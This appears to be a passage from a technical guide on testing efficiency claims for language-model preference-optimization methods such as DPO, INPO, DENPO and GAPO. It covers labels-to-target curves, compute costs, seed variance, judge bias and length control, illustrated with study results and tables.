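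| Responses keep getting longer | Compare win rates on responses of similar length; if the gain disappears, balance the lengths in the training pairs |
| The four responses become nearly identical, or text repeats | Stop and return to an earlier checkpoint; lower the learning rate or add a gate |
| Benchmark accuracy falls while the win rate rises | Read a sample of responses and try a different judge before continuing |
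| In an online run, the reward rises while the judge's win rate falls | Pause; label some current responses and retrain the reward model |
| In an online run, length or KL divergence changes abruptly | Pause at once and read the responses; if they are broken, count the run as failed and change the settings |

If an online run collapses, returning to an earlier checkpoint may recover a usable model, but Asghari and colleagues got a better one by preventing the collapse.

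## How to test a claim of greater efficiency

A claim that one method needs a tenth of the labels another does is based on one level of quality, one resource and one choice of settings for each method. Changing the quality level, resource or settings can shrink the saving or reverse it, so testers should choose all three before seeing any results.

### Three ways to measure a saving

Labels-to-target, n(q), is the smallest number of labels with which a method reaches quality q. The saving from a new method is the ratio

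$$S(q) = \frac{n_{\mathrm{baseline}}(q)}{n_{\mathrm{new}}(q)}$$

A second measure, quality at a fixed budget, compares the results of both methods when each uses the same number of labels or GPU-hours. The win rates in this table are invented.

| Labels | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55% | 51% |
| 3,000 | 58% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 55% |
| 30,000 | 61% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 62% | 62% |
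| 300,000 | 62% | 64% |

The new method reaches 55% with 1,000 labels, a tenth of the 10,000 the baseline needs. Both need 100,000 labels to reach 62%, so the new method saves no labels at that target, and it never reaches 64%. With 10,000 labels each, the new method scores 5 points higher than the baseline, but with 300,000 it scores 2 points lower.

The third measure is the frontier of quality against cost. A run is on the frontier if no other run reaches the same quality at lower cost or higher quality at the same cost. In the table, only the new method's runs are on the frontier up to 30,000 labels, the two methods tie at 100,000, and only the baseline is on the frontier at 300,000. A planner can look up any budget on the frontier, whereas a single ratio applies to only one target.

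The frontier also depends on which resource is measured. Suppose the new method uses six times as much computing per label, roughly the ratio estimated earlier for Google DeepMind's information-directed algorithm. Its tenfold saving in labels at 55% then becomes a 40% saving in computing. At 62%, where it saves no labels, it needs six times as much computing as the baseline.

The number of labels needed to reach a target win rate is an unreliable measure where the curve is nearly flat. The new method gains only one point between 10,000 and 30,000 labels, but a win rate on AlpacaEval has a standard error of almost 2 points. One unlucky measurement could therefore triple the number of labels the method seems to need to reach 60%. Also reporting the difference in win rate at a fixed number of labels makes this problem visible.

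### The procedure

The first step is to set the target quality, including the test prompts, the judge and the opponent, before comparing the methods. Otherwise, the tester can choose the target where the curves are furthest apart. It is better to test at two or three targets than at one.

Next, the testers state which resource is scarce. This is usually labels if people supply them, and GPU-hours if the preference pairs are free. The testers should also record their use of other resources, because a different one may be scarce for some readers.

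The third step is to tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares DPO with a variant over the same 16 combinations of learning rate and β. The variant had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of them, but the higher raw win rate in only 9. Comparing only each method's best setting would not show how often the variant had the advantage. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tuned only the learning rate for two of their baselines. Both performed worse than the starting model, and the researchers drew no conclusions about either method.

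Fourth, the testers plot whole curves. In experiments by Najafi and Fyshe, SimPO's win rate peaked early at about 37% and then fell to between 5% and 20%, so its rank depended on when it was compared. A curve over label counts needs a separate run for each count. A checkpoint halfway through a run on 20,000 labels is not equivalent to a finished run on 10,000, because the learning rate has not yet fallen to its final value. The curves should end at the largest budget tested, unlike those behind the 1,000-fold projection for active selection, which extend further.

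The fifth step is to repeat the runs over several seeds, report the failures, and include them in the expected cost per usable run. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, a method needs a lead of about 4.5 points to pass the usual 5% significance test with three runs per method, or about 3 points with five.

Finally, the testers check abilities that the training did not target. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) report that SimPO and a variant called α-DPO, both applied to Mistral-7B, had almost equal length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, at 32.1% and 32.3%. But SimPO solved 36.6% of the math problems in GSM8K, and α-DPO only 29.3%.

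### XPO, INPO and DENPO

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, June 2026) reports resource use in enough detail to try this procedure. It compares versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with three online methods, including XPO, Xie and colleagues' exploratory version of DPO.

INPO does not assume that every response has a score. Preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so INPO trains towards a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, allowing for a KL penalty. DENPO, the new method, adds to INPO a loss term that keeps the policy close to its own recent responses, and a second policy, the explorer, which is trained to favour responses whose probability rose most in the latest update.

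All methods used 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts in each of three iterations and got their preferences from the same reward model. Other models judged the results, so no judge scored a policy it had helped to train. The table gives averages over three runs, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval.

| Method | Step size | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o mini as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard |
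|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 34.8% | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | – | 47.1% | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO | default | 53.7% | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO | 2 × default | 52.1% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| INPO | 4 × default | 46.3% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| INPO | 8 × default | 30.2% | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO | default | 52.0% | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO | 2 × default | 52.6% | 45.5% | 53.1% |
| DENPO | 4 × default | 57.6% | 47.5% | 51.4% |
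| DENPO | 8 × default | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.1% |

At the default step size, DENPO was no better than INPO. Its advantage came from tolerating larger steps than INPO could. At eight times the default, every INPO run ended up scoring below the starting model on every metric.

Nan and colleagues tuned DENPO and INPO over the same range of step sizes, which is fair, but INPO did best at the smallest step and DENPO at the largest. INPO might therefore improve with an even smaller step and DENPO with an even larger one. They also weakened the KL penalty at the two largest steps, so the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of step size. They report no sweep for XPO, so its last place may partly reflect its settings.

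With each method at its best, DENPO leads INPO by 4.6 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge and by 2.1 with GPT-4 Turbo. The first lead is large compared with the variation between runs, but the second is not convincing with only three runs per method. On MT-Bench, a fourth test, scored out of 10, the gap is 0.05.

#### What each method consumed

Nan and colleagues give the counts per prompt and the measured costs of one run per iteration. Over three iterations they come to:

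| Resource | XPO | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated responses | 960,000 | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| Pairwise preference queries | not applicable | 600,000 | 480,000 |
| Reward-model evaluations | 960,000 | 1,200,000 | 960,000 |
| Generated tokens | 300 million | 162 million | 204 million |
| GPU-hours | 37.7 | 21.5 | 47.9 |

DENPO takes more than twice as many GPU-hours as INPO because it trains two policies in each iteration. But it passes INPO's final AlpacaEval score after only two iterations, with 56.2% against 53.7% under GPT-4o mini. With INPO's final score as the target, the verdict depends on the resource:

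| Resource used to reach 53.7% | INPO | DENPO | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated responses | 480,000 | 320,000 | DENPO, by 33% |
| Preference queries | 600,000 | 320,000 | DENPO, by 47% |
| GPU-hours | 21.5 | 31.3 | INPO, by 31% |

Which method is more efficient also depends on the target score. After one iteration, DENPO trailed INPO on both AlpacaEval scores and had used more than twice as many GPU-hours, so INPO is the better choice for a modest target. For a target of 56%, DENPO is the only option of the two, since no INPO setting averaged above 53.7%.

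If an AI judge labelled every query at $0.015 each, INPO's labels would cost $9,000 and DENPO's $4,800. DENPO's extra 10 GPU-hours would add about $40 at the earlier price of $4.10 per GPU-hour, so DENPO would be much cheaper overall. If a reward model does the labelling, the GPU-hours already include its cost, and INPO is cheaper.

The query counts are also based on a judge that compares two responses at a time. A reward model that scores each response once could make all of INPO's comparisons with 8 scores per prompt instead of the 20 evaluations the study counts, and all of DENPO's with 6 instead of 16.

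#### The run with nearly equal GPU-hours

Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run for three more iterations to roughly match DENPO's computing time. By then the run had used 45.9 GPU-hours, compared with 47.9 for DENPO after three iterations.

| Test | INPO after six iterations | INPO's best earlier checkpoint | DENPO after three iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4o mini | 45.6% | 54.0% | 57.9% |
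| AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | 37.8% | 45.2% | 46.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 33.8% | 51.8% | 54.0% |

The extra training made INPO worse, so the first and last columns compare DENPO with a policy that a developer monitoring the win rate would have stopped training earlier. Against INPO's best checkpoint, DENPO's lead shrinks from 20 points to 2 on Arena-Hard and from 12 to 4 under GPT-4o mini. Each method was run only once, so these smaller leads could be due to chance.

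A second full run with a smaller step would have been a better use of INPO's extra 24 GPU-hours. The matched budget also leaves out the computing time needed to search for a step size. Trying four step sizes once each would take about 190 GPU-hours for DENPO and about 86 for INPO, if each method's runs all take equally long. INPO worked best at its default step size, so a team that used the default without searching would have needed only 21.5 GPU-hours.

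### A second epoch as a control

When a method makes each update slower, a simple control is to give the baseline the same training time. Cho, Kim and Kim did this for their method, GAPO, which modifies SimPO. For each batch, GAPO finds the small change to the weights that would most reduce the average gap between preferred and rejected responses. It then gives less weight to pairs whose gap shrinks a lot under this change. In a test with 20% of the labels deliberately reversed, 30% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had reversed labels.

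The additional passes roughly double the time per update, so one epoch of GAPO on Mistral-7B takes as long as two epochs of SimPO.

| Time on two B200 processors | SimPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 32.1% (one epoch) | 31.5% (half an epoch) |
| 3 hours | 33.0% (two epochs) | 35.7% (one epoch) |

In length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, GAPO has no advantage over SimPO at 1.5 hours, but a longer SimPO run does not reproduce GAPO's result at 3 hours.

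GAPO's 35.7% came from the seed used while developing the method. Across three new seeds, with one epoch each, GAPO averaged 34.5% and SimPO averaged 31.4%. GAPO scored higher with every seed, so the improvement per epoch looks real. However, the matched comparison was not repeated, and GAPO's lead of 2.7 points there would fall to 1.5 if its average from the new seeds replaced the 35.7%.

Cho, Kim and Kim tested a second control, even closer to GAPO, that combines SimPO with sharpness-aware minimization. This general training technique computes gradients at slightly shifted weights and also about doubles the computing per update. The combination scored 34.9% on AlpacaEval, so most of GAPO's gain there may come from shifting the weights rather than from reweighting the pairs. GAPO's lead was clearer on Arena-Hard (22.7% against 20.1%) and GSM8K (40.3% against 38.6%).

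### When the judge decides the ranking

Claims of greater efficiency usually rely on a language model to judge quality, and the choice of judge can change which method wins. The risk is greatest when the judge also supplied the training labels. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favour models trained on data from a related model. This bias is harder to detect than other known biases of judges. Tsai and colleagues report that the study's measure of this favouritism averaged about 24% when the judge had also generated the data, and 3% to 9% when the judge and the model that generated the data came from the same family.

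Tsai and colleagues had this problem in their own test of Direct Nash Optimization, which trains a policy on its own responses and a teacher's. GPT-4o was the teacher, the annotator and the final judge. Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. When a larger Llama model replaced GPT-4o as teacher and annotator, the gain was 62% as large. The other 38% could come from better data or from GPT-4o's bias as a judge toward policies it helped train, and the experiment cannot separate the two. When the opponent was the older GPT-4-0613, the policy trained with the larger Llama model kept only 45% of the gain.

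Using a different judge for evaluation helps only if that judge agrees with people. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users had voted on. The responses came from nine systems, and the table shows how many of the 36 possible pairs of systems each judge ranked in a different order from the human votes.

| Judge | Rank correlation with people | Pairs of systems in a different order | Same verdict after swapping the responses |
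|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 79% |

Neither the most consistent judge nor the largest agreed most closely with people, and collecting more verdicts would not have solved the problem. With Flash-Lite as the judge, up to 100 verdicts per pair reliably gave the human answer on 22 of the 23 pairs where people had a clear preference. With Luna, they did so on only 7.

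A second judge helped mainly by filtering out a bad judge's errors. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were right on 22, no better than either alone. Haiku and Luna agreed on only 8 pairs and were right on 7. Without human votes, a tester cannot tell which of these two cases applies. The systems in this study came from different companies, so checkpoints trained from one model might give different results.

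A judge's preference for its own model family can also change a ranking. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientific tasks, the judge GPT-5.6 Sol's excess preference for its own answers was about twice the gap between the top two models. It also ranked a sibling model second of nine, which the other two judges ranked fourth.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a study of data efficiency, compares ways of choosing which preferences to collect, including random selection and an entropy rule. The ranking of the methods depended on the evaluator. The AI judges did not consistently reproduce the human ranking, although the human raters also disagreed substantially.

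The ranking of two methods can stay the same when the judge changes. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares a variant of GRPO with the original on two datasets, using two judges and three versions of the judging prompt. The variant won every comparison, but its win rate was 67% to 75% on one dataset and ranged from 50.1%, nearly a tie, to 56% on the other.

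### Longer answers

Controlling for response length can also reverse a ranking. In experiments by Cho, Kim and Kim on Mistral-7B, a method called CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% against 24.9%) but a lower one after length control (23.8% against 26.8%).

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports response lengths alongside Arena-Hard win rates. Starting from a supervised fine-tuned model, the paper's method, AttentionPO, came first with 49.7%, ahead of SimPO with 47.0%. The paper cites the fact that AttentionPO's responses were shorter than the starting model's as evidence that verbosity did not cause the gain. But they averaged 1,157 tokens and SimPO's averaged 796, so length could still explain AttentionPO's lead over SimPO. Starting from an instruct model, AttentionPO scored 52.1%, behind DPO, SimPO and a length-regularised version of DPO.

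The DENPO comparison has a similar gap. Its token counts work out to about 425 tokens per response for DENPO during training and 340 for INPO. AlpacaEval's length control should remove most of the effect, but Arena-Hard's standard win rate isn't corrected for length. A length-controlled win rate can still be misleading. Tsai and colleagues cite a study in which one fixed response, designed to fool the judge, got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval.

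A small human-labelled sample can correct a judge's bias without a theory of where it comes from. The correction, called prediction-powered inference, is

$$w_{\mathrm{corrected}} = w_{\mathrm{judge}}^{\mathrm{all}} + \left(w_{\mathrm{human}}^{\mathrm{sample}} - w_{\mathrm{judge}}^{\mathrm{sample}}\right)$$

Suppose the judge gives a win rate of 58% on all the test prompts. If it gives 60% on a random sample where people give 54%, its win rate is 6 points too high, and the corrected win rate is 52%. In a simulated example in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a judge's bias toward length almost exactly cancels a real improvement of 1.5 points out of 25.

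The sample of human labels has to be large enough, though. If people and the judge disagree on a quarter of the prompts, 100 human labels give the correction a standard error of about 5 points. With 400 labels, which cost $200 at $0.50 each, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

### Costs left out of the count

Counting labels can miss what a method uses in their place. Direct Nash Optimization, for example, also needs a response from a stronger teacher for every prompt. Tsai and colleagues found that three cut-down versions, including one without these responses, scored 6 to 10 points lower. A comparison that counted only preference labels would credit the algorithm with quality that came from the teacher.

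Some of the generation may be unnecessary. Varying the number of responses the policy wrote per prompt from one to seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points, so writing only one would have saved most of that generation with little effect on the win rate. However, each setting was run only once.

### A checklist applied to one claim

GAPO passed SimPO's one-epoch score after three-quarters of an epoch. Cho, Kim and Kim say this 25% reduction in training examples suggests better data efficiency.

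| Question | Answer for GAPO |
|---|---|
| What is the target quality? | SimPO's score after one epoch, 32.1%; GAPO had reached 33.0% |
| Which resource does the method save? | Training examples; it saves labels only if developers buy fewer from the start |
| What happens to the other resources? | Training takes about 2.25 hours instead of 1.5, or 50% longer |
| Did both methods get equal tuning? | Uncertain: SimPO followed a published recipe, while tests on AlpacaEval itself informed GAPO's extra settings |
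| Does the saving hold along the whole curve? | In examples, GAPO is ahead at three-quarters of an epoch and at one; in hours, it is slightly behind at 1.5 and ahead at 3 |
| Is the lead larger than the variation between seeds? | No: it is 0.9 points in one run, and SimPO's standard deviation is 1.4 |
| Did other abilities suffer? | Apparently not: after a full epoch, GSM8K is higher than with SimPO and a science test is equal |
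| Could the judge or response length explain the lead? | Length is controlled, but the claim uses only one benchmark |
| Does the claim extrapolate? | No, both scores are measured |
| Does the count include search? | No: the study tried four sizes of weight change and four batch sizes |

The claim is plausible but unproven. A direct test would train GAPO on a random 75% of the pairs, with a complete learning-rate schedule, and SimPO on all of them. Running five seeds of each would take about 38 GPU-hours, or about $150 at $4.10 per GPU-hour, although B200s cost more than that. If the test confirmed the claim, GAPO would save about 15,000 labels on a dataset the size of UltraFeedback. Those labels would cost $7,500 from people or $225 from an AI judge.
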